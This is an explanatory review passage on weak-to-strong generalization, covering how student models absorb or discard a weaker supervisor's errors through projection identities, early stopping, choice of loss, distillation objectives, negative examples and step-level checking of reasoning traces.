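*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent with agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's thoughts and actions and the environment's responses. The agents shopped on a simulated website (WebShop), carried out simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) or did household tasks (AlfWorld), and the environment scored each attempt.

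The weak agent, Llama2-7B, first learned from expert demonstrations and then attempted each training task several times. The researchers merged its attempts into a tree, in which attempts with the same opening actions share a path until they diverge. They used the tree to train Llama2-13B in two ways. In the first, they found points where two attempts diverged and ended with different scores, and trained the student to prefer the better continuation. In the second, they searched the tree for the path with the best average scores and trained the student to imitate it.

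| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong agent, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong agent, preferred continuations | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong agent, best path in the tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The strong agent that learned from the weak agent's attempts did better than a copy trained on expert demonstrations. It's unclear whether the strong agent had also learned from the demonstrations first. If it had, the attempts supplemented the expert data rather than replacing it.

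Training on a much weaker model's attempts did not lower Llama3-8B's score on WebShop. After training on expert demonstrations, Llama3-8B scored 60.8 and Llama2-7B scored 47.1. When Llama3-8B was trained on Llama2-7B's attempts, it scored 61.3 with preferred continuations and 63.7 with the best path. With attempts by the stronger Llama2-13B, it scored 62.0 and 65.3.

This differs from the fall on MATH with the 0.5B teacher, probably because the environment's scores had already separated good attempts from bad ones. The student never had to imitate a failed attempt as if it were a good one. Failures served as examples to avoid, or lowered a path's average score so that the search passed over it. The main comparisons don't include a strong agent that imitates the failed attempts, so they have no equivalent of the wrong-answer runs in mathematics. They show that a weak agent's failures are useful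 when something reliable marks them as failures, but not whether a strong agent could identify them on its own.

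## A linear model of which errors reach the student

In the agent experiments, the environment's scores marked the failed attempts. A student without such marks can still lose some of its supervisor's errors, because it may be unable to reproduce them. Theorists have worked out exactly which errors a student loses when its training amounts to fitting a straight line or a flat surface to the supervisor's labels.

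### Two supervisors with wrong prices

Pens cost 3 dollars each, and two supervisors each label the price of one, two, three and four pens. Every label is wrong by one dollar. The student can only learn rules of the form price = *a* + *b* × number of pens, and it picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of squared differences from the labels.

| Pens | True price | Erratic supervisor | Its student | Steady supervisor | Its student |
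|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

Both supervisors have a mean squared error of 1. The erratic supervisor's prices are too high, too low, too low and too high. A straight line can't follow that pattern, so the best-fitting line is the true price. The steady supervisor's prices are always a dollar too high. A straight line can fit that error exactly, so the student copies it in full.

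### The two identities

A list of four prices is a point in four-dimensional space, with one dimension per price. The lists the student can produce form a flat surface in that space. Training picks the point on the surface nearest to the supervisor's labels, just as the point on a floor nearest to a lamp is the one directly below it. This point is the projection of the labels onto the surface.

Any list *h* splits into a part *Ph* that lies in the surface and a part *Qh* perpendicular to it. Let ‖*h*‖² be the average of the squared entries. Since the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

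$$\|h\|^2 = \|Ph\|^2 + \|Qh\|^2$$

Now write the supervisor's labels as *f* + *e*, the target plus the supervisor's error. The student learns the projection of the labels, *Pf* + *Pe*. Subtracting the target, which is *Pf* + *Qf*, leaves the student's own error:

$$(Pf + Pe) - (Pf + Qf) = Pe - Qf$$

These two terms are also at right angles, so the student's risk, meaning its mean squared error against the target, is

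$$\text{student's risk} = \|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

The supervisor's risk is ‖*e*‖², or ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖². Subtracting the student's risk gives the student's gain over its supervisor:

$$\text{gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - \|Qf\|^2$$

The student keeps the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and loses the rest, but it also loses any part of the target that it can't represent. It beats its supervisor only if the error it loses is larger than the part of the target it loses. In the pen example, the target is a straight line, so *Qf* is zero and the student can't do worse than its supervisor.

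The case of one supervisor and a target the student can represent comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They consider a pretrained model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general identities, which also cover targets the student cannot represent and mixtures of several supervisors.

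### Equal errors, unequal students

Suppose the space has two dimensions, the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis, and risk is the squared distance from the target. The target is (3, 1.41), so the student can't match its vertical coordinate, whose square is about 2.

| | Error (horizontal, vertical) | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
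| Supervisor B | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −1 |

The supervisors are equally accurate, but one student does better than its supervisor and the other does worse. Li and Cai get the same numbers from a slightly different setup, with two equally likely errors on each side instead of one.

A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how good its student is. With a supervisor's risk of 5, the student's risk in this example can be anything from 2 to 7, depending on the direction of the supervisor's error. A less accurate supervisor can produce a better student. A supervisor with the error (0, 3) has a risk of 9, but its student has a risk of 2, the lowest possible for this student.

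This matters to a developer who combines several supervisors and, as is usual, gives the most accurate ones the most weight. Li and Cai prove that this can make the avoidable part of the student's risk larger than it would be under the best weighting by any factor, because it nearly discards a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out. In an artificial set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had a pattern. All of their experiments are synthetic, and they don't show how often developers go wrong by relying on accuracy in practice.

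There is some evidence from language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked how a student that scores 60 percent can reach 75 after training on a supervisor that scores 70. They measured how similar student and supervisor were before training, for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that the gain depends on accuracy and on how well the two models complement each other. The supervisors gave labels without reasoning, and the training loss wasn't plain imitation, so the result may not carry over to traces.

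### Estimating the gain without true answers

In general, we can't compute *Pe* and *Qe* without knowing the target. But if the target is within the student's reach, *Qf* is zero, and we can compute *Qe* as the difference between the supervisor's labels and the trained student's answers. Charikar and colleagues call its square the misfit. They prove that the gain is at least the misfit, even when the student's options form a convex set (one that contains every point between any two of its points) instead of a whole flat surface.

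They tested this on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The strong model was a pretrained chemistry model with 12 layers, and the weak ones had two. The gain was close to the misfit. On one data set, the student with the lowest predicted error (its supervisor's error minus the misfit) also had the lowest true error of the eight students. But all eight did worse than predicted, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1. A second theorem allows for such a gap by adding error terms for when the student can only represent the target approximately and when the number of labels is limited.

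The misfit is misleading when the student cannot learn a large part of the target, because the misfit then includes that part. In the two-dimensional example, student B has a misfit of 5.8 but a gain of −1.

Charikar and colleagues produced the extreme case by having the better model supervise the worse one. The labels were then nearly perfect, and the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened with the small network supervising the large one when they gave both little pretraining data, because the small network then learned the better representation. In this theory, a strong student is one with a good representation, and it need not be the larger model.

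### Early stopping

A large language model can probably represent almost any mistake its supervisor makes. For such a student, *Qe* is close to zero, so the identities predict almost no gain. Yet strong students often beat their supervisors. One explanation is that their training stops before they have learned everything in the labels.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied this in a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the second. The weak teacher has few units in its first layer and the strong student has many. The student learns different directions at different speeds. If a direction has speed ψ, then after training for a time *t* the student has learned this fraction of the label's part in that direction:

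$$s = 1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

Suppose the target is (4, 0) and the supervisor's labels are (4, 2), so the supervisor's risk is 4. The student learns the first direction at speed 1 and the second at speed 0.1.

| Training time | Student's answer | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 16.0 |
| 1 | (2.53, 0.19) | 2.2 |
| 3 | (3.80, 0.52) | 0.3 |
| 10 | (4.00, 1.26) | 1.6 |
| 100 | (4.00, 2.00) | 4.0 |

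The student passes its supervisor, reaches its best point at about time 3 and then slowly learns the error. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern when their students' accuracy peaked within the first pass through the data. Early stopping helps here only because the student learns the target faster than the error.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived formulas for the student's risk at every stopping time. One part of the risk falls as the student learns the target, and the other rises as it learns the teacher's errors. After unlimited training, the student reproduces the teacher. They also found that if the target has size 1, the student's risk can't fall below the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with a risk of 0.1 can produce a student with a risk of 0.01 at best. For some simple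 targets, stopping at the right time achieves an improvement of this order. The formulas are approximations that they checked in simulations but haven't fully proved for the networks themselves.

By the same rule, a poor teacher can't produce an excellent student. If the teacher's risk is 0.9, the student's is at least 0.81. Medvedev and colleagues proved for a broad class of such models that the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In its model, a student trained with a penalty on large weights can keep improving with more data even when its teacher doesn't. The results probably differ because the teachers' errors have different sources. In Medvedev and colleagues' models, the teacher learns from unlimited data, so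 its errors come from what it can't represent, and its labels don't contain the missing part of the target. A teacher that learns from a limited sample can also pick up noise, which a student can average away.

Early stopping complicates the identities. If the student has learned a fraction *s* of the label *f* + *e* in some direction, its squared error there is

$$\big(s(f+e) - f\big)^2 = s^2e^2 + (1-s)^2f^2 - 2s(1-s)ef$$

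The last term is zero if the student has learned all of the label or none of it, and otherwise it can help or hurt. Li and Cai give an example with *s* = ½ and a target of 1. A supervisor that answers 2 produces a student that answers 1, while a perfect supervisor produces a student that answers ½. So a student that learns only part of the label can do better with a supervisor that overstates the target.

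### More labels don't always help

The projection identities assume unlimited labels, so none of their terms shrink as the data grows. With ten thousand more price labels from the steady supervisor, its student would still predict prices a dollar too high.

More labels can even make the student worse. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), teacher and student are identical linear models, and the student trains until it fits its labels exactly. It can still beat the teacher if the number of labels is in a middle range. With few labels, the student's answer is projected onto a small surface determined by the examples it saw. If the surface is too small, it excludes the target, and if it is too large, it lets in the teacher's noise. The paper also cites a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually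 eliminated the student's advantage. This may partly explain why Llama2-70b did better with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt than after training on 7,000, although prompting differs from training in other ways.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They suppose that a model first picks a hidden concept, such as a persona, and then answers accordingly. Fine-tuning should change how often the student picks each concept. The weak supervisor picks concepts in the right proportions, but its answers within each concept are biased. They prove that a student fitted to a combination of its own original data and the weak labels doesn't converge to the target, even with unlimited examples, because both sources are biased.

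In their experiment on GSM8K word problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. In a small test with personas, training GPT-4o-mini directly on weak models' answers made it less accurate. Sorting GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters and training it on the cluster closest to the weak answers taught it the persona without lowering accuracy. This is a very pure form of elicitation, because the weak answers were used only to select among answers the strong model could already give.

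### Comparing the model with real students

The identities account well for Burns and colleagues' results with simple classifiers. Students barely improved on a supervisor they could reproduce exactly, because *Qe* is then zero, leaving no room for a gain. They easily beat randomly flipped labels, because random errors point in every direction equally and the student can represent only a small part of them. A student that fits *k* adjustable numbers to *N* labels keeps, on average, a share *k*/*N* of the squared random error, which is 1 percent for 100 adjustable numbers and 10,000 labels.

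The same reasoning fits the contrast between random and consistent errors in Krestnikov's small models. A single false rule is a simple pattern that the student can represent as easily as the true one. The sign-dropping supervisor is like the steady supervisor of pen prices.

The identities account less well for the effect of student size. Under them, a larger student with a richer representation loses less of the target but keeps more of the error, so with long enough training it should copy more mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer. Early stopping could reconcile the identities with this finding if larger models learn the task much faster than they learn the supervisor's mistakes, but none of these studies measured those speeds in a language model.

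The linear model's frozen representation is a bigger limitation than its squared loss. Language models train on log probabilities, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the link between misfit and gain to a much wider family of losses. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the set of functions the student can easily learn shifts during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) analyzed students that do learn new features. With plenty of data, these students also corrected errors in the labels early in training and could get worse later.

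The model also leaves out what the student could do before training. Its student starts from zero and is always compared with the supervisor. The model therefore can't predict when a student will fall below its own starting score, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on MATH, or what share of the gain from clean traces remains when the traces are flawed.

The theory fits traces less well than it fits labels. The model treats the supervisor's output as a list of separate numbers, each with its own error. In Maya's trace with the carried error, all three results are off by one, so the model counts three equal errors, although only the first line is false. It can't distinguish between a false step and a true step that starts from a false number.

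The linear model also leaves out what happens when the student writes its own trace. The squared size of an error doesn't show whether later steps will build on it. The model doesn't represent the order of steps, so it can't explain why shuffled steps did much more damage than wrong digits at moderate doses.

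## How the training objective changes what is copied

The linear model assumes that a student fits whatever its supervisor supplies. But developers can use a flawed trace in several ways, and the choice changes what the student learns. The student can imitate the trace, match the teacher's probabilities, continue from the flaw and be rewarded for reaching a right answer, or learn to avoid the trace.

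### Imitation with less weight on unlikely tokens

The second loss that Yu and colleagues tried on wrong-answer traces replaces the standard −log *p* for each token with −*p*. The gradients differ by one factor:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p)$$

A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets 100 times as much weight under −log *p* as under −*p*, while a token with a probability of 0.95 gets about the same weight under both. The table shows how much one training step raises a token's score in Maya's first calculation.

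| Token after "4 × 3 =" | Student's probability | Push under −log *p*, which is 1 − *p* | Push under −*p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 13 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

With −*p*, the push towards the error is about a fifth as strong as the push towards the right digits, instead of twenty times as strong. A student trained with −*p* should therefore learn fewer of the errors to which it assigns low probability.

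This protection wouldn't last against a consistent error. Suppose the sign-dropping supervisor trained a student that initially gave the right sign a probability of 0.95. The first push away from that sign would be almost 60 times weaker with −*p* than with −log *p*. But the average −*p* loss is lowest when the student always drops the sign, so with enough training the student would drop the sign more consistently than its supervisor. The experiments by Yu and colleagues don't test this.

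In their experiments, the −*p* loss didn't noticeably filter out errors. With either loss, students trained on wrong traces scored on average about a point lower in mathematics than those trained on correct ones. There may have been little to filter, because the steps after a single mistake follow from it and shouldn't have low probability under the student.

The choice of loss mattered much more when trace length changed. Yu and colleagues compared short solutions from a public collection (426 tokens on average) with the teacher's ordinary traces (1,337) and its extended-thinking traces (9,062). Each cell gives the average score with −log *p*, then with −*p*.

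| Student | Short traces | Medium traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

On long traces, −*p* trails by 5 to 29 points, and Qwen2.5-7B scored lower after training with it than before (20.1). Yu and colleagues explain that long traces contain many unlikely tokens that matter, such as a "wait" or "alternatively" that begins a change of approach, and that models learn these too weakly with −*p*. They also note that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama wrote much longer answers after training with −*p* than with −log *p* (about 29,000 tokens against 14,000 for Qwen2.5-7B), as if they hadn't learned when to stop. But the two Qwen3 students wrote shorter answers with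 −*p*, so a failure to stop can't explain their lower scores. The three sets of traces also come from different sources, and Yu and colleagues didn't tune the training settings separately for each loss.

The student may assign low probability to a step because it would never make that error, or because the step is useful but it hasn't learned to take it. A loss that depends only on this probability treats both cases the same way.

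### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A written trace shows only the token that the teacher chose. If the teacher wrote "13" but gave "12" a probability of 0.45, the trace hides how close the choice was. A developer with access to the teacher can train the student on all of these probabilities, usually by minimizing a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It has two directions. For a teacher *T*, a student *S* and every possible next token *v*,

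$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the loss is high when the student gives low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so the loss is high mainly when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Training on sampled traces with a −log *p* loss is equivalent, on average, to minimizing forward KL on the teacher's own text.

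Suppose only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The table shows how strongly a training step raises that token's score in the student.

| Student's probability for the teacher's token | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL resembles −*p* in that it barely teaches a token that the student has almost ruled out.

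Tang and Yang (2026) tested how on-policy distillation affects facts and reasoning in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. The facts were 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. A student can't work out one entry from the others, so it has to memorize them all. Each problem applies seven tables to eight four-digit numbers, either in a chain, where each step uses the previous result, or in a tree, where the student has to work out separate branches and remember their results to combine later.

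The student first learned 20 tables and how to solve chains. The researchers then turned copies of it into teachers. One teacher also learned the other five tables, and another learned to solve trees. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts, and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every position.

Students trained with reverse KL on the tree teacher solved 79 percent of problems with tree shapes that no model had seen in training, averaged over four models. When the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, they solved 0.7 percent. Students trained on the teacher with extra tables learned only 13 percent of single lookups. The table compares the two KL directions for Qwen3-4B.

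| Objective | New facts, single lookups | New tree shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Reverse KL | 10.9 | 76.8 |
| Forward KL | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| A mixture that weights the two directions for each token | 64.3 | 86.4 |

Forward KL transferred facts much better than reverse KL, but the two transferred the order of reasoning equally well. Gemma-2-2B showed the same difference on facts, with 94 percent for forward KL and 33 percent for reverse KL. Forward KL did just as well on facts when the training text came from the teacher. On trees, training on the student's own attempts gave higher accuracy in three of four comparisons.

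Tang and Yang attribute the result on facts to the student giving the right entry a negligible probability. This explanation only holds if the student puts most of its probability on a wrong digit. A student that guessed evenly among ten digits would give the right one a probability of 0.1, and reverse KL would still push that probability up strongly.

The test on real material used only reverse KL. The student's accuracy on 809 questions about events of 2026 fell from 11.3 to 9.6 percent, although its teacher scored 84.6 percent. On 201 competition problems, a second teacher that scored 43.8 percent raised the student's accuracy from 17.4 to 23.9 percent, a gain of 13 problems. Distilling from the first teacher also produced a gain of four problems on this set.

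None of these teachers was deliberately given false facts. But a false table entry would look exactly like a true one to the student, so forward KL would presumably pass on both equally readily, and reverse KL would pass on few of either. Reverse KL would therefore filter out new information of any kind, whether true or false. A teacher that combined branches in the wrong order would probably pass on that mistake under either objective.

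Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, split the students' attempts by whether the teacher's token-level signals were noisy, and trained students on either part or on everything. All three groups improved at about the same rate, and Ding and Zhang suspect that the gains don't come from matching the teacher at all. According to Tang and Yang, the same study matched the reasoning gains without a teacher by suppressing tokens to which the student itself gave low probability. This would be elicitation, but it can't explain the tree result, where a copy of the student was useless as a teacher.

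The choice of text the teacher comments on can matter as much as the direction of the KL divergence. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) notes that a student's own attempts can lead to situations where a noisy teacher's feedback is less useful.

### Continuing from a flawed beginning

A student can practice recovering from a wrong step instead of copying it. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write first steps for competition problems, each with one subtle error. One such step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, which inverts the fraction in the correct formula. A careful student could notice the error because a seven-sided polygon would then have angles of 252 degrees, which is impossible.

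The student, Qwen3-4B, received the problem and this beginning and wrote the rest. The prompt told it to correct any errors it noticed. It earned 1 for the right final answer and −1 for anything else. Training compared two attempts at the same problem and made the more successful one more likely. Apart from scaling, each update follows

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, e)$$

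where *x* is the problem, *e* is the flawed beginning, *yᵢ* is what the student wrote after it, *Rᵢ* is the reward and *R̄* is the average reward of the attempts. The flawed beginning is only context, so training never makes the student more likely to write it. If both attempts succeed or both fail, the student learns nothing from them.

The researchers trained one version of the model on clean problems and others on problems with partial solutions containing calculation errors, reasoning errors or both. They tested each version on 100 problems without a partial solution and 100 with a flawed one.

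| Training | Clean problems | After a flawed beginning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Clean problems only | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Training on both kinds of error did not hurt performance on clean problems. Its advantage after a flawed beginning is only five problems, about one standard error of the difference, and the paper acknowledges that the error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions. The paper also suggests that clean-only training makes a model more easily misled, but that rests on a single problem. The gain from 31 to 41 on clean problems, which the paper calls statistically significant, is only about one and a half standard errors.

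GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed beginnings for both training and testing, so some of the advantage could come from learning to distrust that model's style. The best student still got 17 fewer problems right when it had to start from a flawed step.

Ikram and colleagues also gave a student flawed work to continue, but their training target taught it to carry the errors through, while the target here may have taught a student to repair them.

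### Moving away from wrong traces

A student can also learn to make wrong traces less likely. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, call their version reinforcement distillation. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 78,000 correct traces from an open data set. They then trained it on 53,000 problems with one correct trace *y*<sub>w</sub> and one wrong trace *y*<sub>l</sub> each, using the loss

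$$L = -\frac{\log p(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a trace. Minimizing *L* raises the probability of the correct trace and lowers that of the wrong one. At α = 0 it is ordinary imitation of correct traces. At α = 1 both terms count equally.

The second term can destabilize training because log *p* has no lower limit. Its push against a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is strongest on tokens to which the student already gives almost no probability. With α = 1 and a high learning rate, the student's accuracy on MATH rose to about 81 percent and then collapsed, as the probabilities of correct and wrong traces both fell sharply. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between correct and wrong traces. A wrong trace consists largely of good steps, so penalizing the whole trace makes those steps less likely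 too. At α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, the student didn't collapse.

The table gives average scores on five benchmarks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and SimPO are established methods for training on pairs of better and worse responses. Their training signal weakens as the student learns to tell better responses from worse ones.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Three passes over the correct traces | 41.9 |
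| Three passes, then DPO | 47.2 |
| Three passes, then SimPO | 47.2 |
| Three passes, then α = 1 | 47.7 |
| Three passes, then α = 0.8 | 48.3 |
| Five passes over the correct traces | 45.8 |
| Five passes, then α = 0.8 | 49.5 |

The 6.4-point gain after three passes over the correct traces overstates the value of the wrong ones, since two more passes over the correct traces would have given 3.9 points. The 3.7-point gain after five passes is a fairer estimate, because imitation had roughly stopped helping by then. The stage that penalizes wrong traces also trains on correct ones, but at α = 0.2, where the student mostly imitates the correct traces, accuracy on MATH stayed near its starting level, so the penalty does seem to help. Oddly, in the best run after three passes, the student's scores improved even though it became less likely to write either the wrong traces or the correct ones it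 was supposed to imitate.

Xu and colleagues argue that the method broadens what the student can do, which they measured by counting the problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts. After three passes with α = 0.8, it solved about four more AIME problems than before and about four fewer AMC problems. The other three benchmarks rose by at most about two points. Most of the gain again comes from the student more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

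An earlier method kept the wrong traces out of the student's main training and let it draw on them selectively. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Turning Dust into Gold*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write eight solutions to each MATH problem. They trained one small LoRA adapter on the wrong solutions by ordinary imitation and froze it. Next they trained a second adapter on the correct solutions, and a small attention module decided, at each layer, how much of the frozen adapter's output to add or subtract:

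$$h_{\text{out}} = a_{\text{pos}}\,V h_{\text{pos}} + a_{\text{neg}}\,V h_{\text{neg}}, \qquad -0.5 \le a_{\text{neg}} \le 0.5$$

Here *h*<sub>pos</sub> and *h*<sub>neg</sub> are the outputs of the adapters trained on correct and wrong solutions, *V* is a learned matrix, and the weights *a* depend on the current input. The table shows the accuracy of the student, LLaMA-7B, on MATH.

| Use of the solutions | From GPT-3.5 | From GPT-4 |
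|---|---|---|
| Imitate the correct ones only | 5.29 | 5.59 |
| Imitate correct and wrong ones together | 3.03 | 4.49 |
| Imitate the correct ones, penalize the wrong ones | 4.96 | 6.03 |
| Two adapters | 6.81 | 6.83 |

The same wrong solutions lowered the score when the student imitated them and seemed to raise it when the student could subtract them. But most of the improvement came from the architecture. The same two-adapter design scored 6.58 when trained only on correct solutions from GPT-3.5, so the wrong solutions accounted for 0.23 of the 1.52-point gain. The score was 6.30 when the module could add the frozen adapter's output but not subtract it.

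The weight on the wrong-solution adapter tended to start positive and turn negative during a solution. Li, Yuan and colleagues think wrong solutions help the student plan and show it which detailed steps to avoid. This fits the idea that a wrong trace often has a sound plan, though the student solved only about one problem in fifteen.

### What training reveals about the error

The four uses differ in what they reveal about the error to the student.

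| Use of the flawed trace | Effect on a wrong step | What it reveals about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with −log *p* | Raises its probability, most strongly if the student finds it unlikely | Nothing |
| Imitation with −*p* | Raises its probability, but barely if the student finds it unlikely | Nothing |
| Forward or reverse KL | Moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities | Nothing, except where the teacher itself was unsure |
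| Flawed beginning, reward for the right answer | Leaves it alone and trains what comes after | That carrying on from it leads to a wrong answer |
| Negative example | Lowers its probability, along with the rest of the trace | That something in the trace is wrong |

Rewards and negative examples add information from checking final answers, which applies to a whole trace rather than to individual steps. Pairing a correct trace with a wrong one for the same problem helps a little in locating the steps responsible for the result, because the training updates on steps that appear in both partly cancel. In their agent experiments, Ye and colleagues located these steps more precisely by comparing attempts from the point where they diverged.

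A supervisor who can't check answers can't use either method, and one whose checks are wrong, or even random, may train the student to do something unintended. Even an accurate check of final answers accepts senseless reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and training then makes that reasoning more likely.

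## Correct answers reached by invalid steps

Most of the evidence that students discard errors comes from final answers. A student that solves more problems after training on flawed traces may have stopped making the errors, or it may reach correct answers despite them. Telling these apart requires checking the steps in both the training traces and the student's output.

### Unsound traces in the correct-answer set

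Chandra and colleagues read traces by hand and found that four of the ten correct-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT were fundamentally flawed, while six of its ten wrong-answer traces had only minor faults. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, the counts were two and seven.

In one problem, a pupil must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are 9 ways to do this: 3 with both mathematics courses, 3 with algebra only and 3 with geometry only. One Gemma trace counts the 3 programs with both mathematics courses, then counts the same programs twice more under other descriptions and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, without ever considering programs with only one mathematics course. Another Gemma trace splits the problem into the right three cases but counts 6 ways, not 3, to choose two courses from three,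 and gets 15. A filter that checks only final answers keeps the first trace and discards the second, even though the second has the better method.

With only ten traces, finding four flawed ones is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The sample also includes only questions the teacher sometimes gets wrong, and lucky answers are probably rarer on easy questions.

Still, the retained gains in earlier sections compare two sets of traces that each mix sound and unsound reasoning, not flawed traces with sound ones. The invented student went from 40 percent to 55 with flawed traces and to 60 with correct ones, a retained gain of 75 percent. If traces with only sound steps would have taken it to 65, the flawed traces retained 15 of 25 points, or 60 percent. The size of this effect is unknown because the studies that compared the two sets sorted traces by final answer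 and didn't train a student on traces with checked steps.

### Checking every step with a program

Puduppully and colleagues' artificial word problems allow an exact check of the reasoning, because the program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea, the number of manatees in a salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the number of organs in the marsh. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 0 follows 22.

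| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| Manatees in the marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs in the marsh | 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14 |

A trace is valid if it defines each name before using it, computes each quantity from exactly the inputs it depends on, gets the arithmetic right, and ends with the quantity requested. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic check. Adding the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea fails the dependency check, even though the first two numbers are both 21 and the sum is the same. The program separately checks whether the final answer is correct.

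The student had trained only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. The researchers tested it on 4,096 problems at each depth.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| All invalid traces | 49 | 810 | 2,361 |
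| Share of invalid traces with a correct answer | 41% | 32% | 32% |

Correct answers with invalid traces became more common because the student made more mistakes. On problems beyond the training depth, about a third of invalid traces still reached the right answer, however deep the problem was (last row).

On 23-operation problems, 352 of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers didn't parse. In one of these, the student used a capital letter it had never defined, which a human reader might forgive. Another 377 used the wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity or the step's result happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the mistake's effect on the answer. None of the 750 failed the arithmetic check.

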